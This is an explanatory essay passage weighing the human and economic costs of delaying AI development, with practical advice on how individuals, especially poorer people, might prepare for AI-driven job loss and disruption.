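Delaying AI can harm the people the delay is meant to protect. About 62 million people die every year, and some of those who die during a delay might have lived if AI had produced cures sooner. Amodei, who wants to slow down, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. Delay would also postpone economic growth. If AI would raise a poor country's annual growth by two percentage points, as UNDP expects for Asia and the Pacific, a year's delay would leave the country about 2% poorer than it would otherwise have been.

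The poorest would lose less from a delay in AI than the number of deaths among them suggests. Nearly 5 million children under five die each year, mostly from causes that doctors can already prevent or treat. New drugs will not save children whose parents cannot get existing ones, although AI might help by making care cheaper. Delay would do much more harm to people with motor neurone disease, because existing treatments do little for them. Governments could reduce that harm by continuing to fund AI for medicine while slowing the research that makes AI generally more capable.

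A year's delay would not prepare people by itself. A household that saved a tenth of its income for a year would have enough to cover about six weeks of spending, and many households cannot save that much. At the current rate, 100 million more people would come online, leaving 1.9 billion offline. Most of the benefit would come from what companies and governments did with the time, such as making AI safer, registering households for emergency payments and filling stockpiles. If they did none of this, the delay would hurt poor people and leave them nearly as unprepared as before.

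### What individuals can do

Savings are the most useful private preparation for someone who might lose a job, because they help in almost any crisis in which money keeps its value. They also give that person time to look for work or wait for government help. Some other precautions are cheap. Automatic software updates and two-factor authentication cost nothing, and a few good masks and two weeks' food would let a family stay at home at the start of an epidemic.

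Choosing skills is harder. If there is a 10% chance each year that AI will take over an occupation, someone who starts a six-year course has only a 53% chance of finishing before it does. For a six-month course, the chance is about 95%. Short courses are safer, other things being equal, although the law may protect licensed professions such as medicine for longer.

Moving to a rich country with a strong welfare state would give people better institutions and defences, and eventually a say in decisions. But it usually requires money or a qualification that the country wants, so the people who most need to move are the least able to. Citizenship generally takes years, and until then a newcomer may have no vote and limited rights to benefits.

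People can also use what influence they have to protect others. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention voting, choosing which companies to buy AI from, and reporting misconduct. They think AI researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed agreed limits, but the researchers would have to do this before AI could replace them.

Access to the newest tools could also be a burden. Some people expect that anyone who has it would have to watch events day and night and keep guessing which company or technology to rely on. They compare this to trading cryptocurrencies, whose markets never close. One trader recalls setting alarms for important news and rarely sleeping more than three hours at a stretch. Other people expect a two-year transition to be mostly boring, because nobody can stay excited for that long.

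Traders choose to compete, but many other people would not have to. A nurse with a guaranteed income could ignore most new tools until her hospital adopted them. A freelance translator with no savings would have to try each new tool as it appeared, because a rival who learned it first could take her customers.
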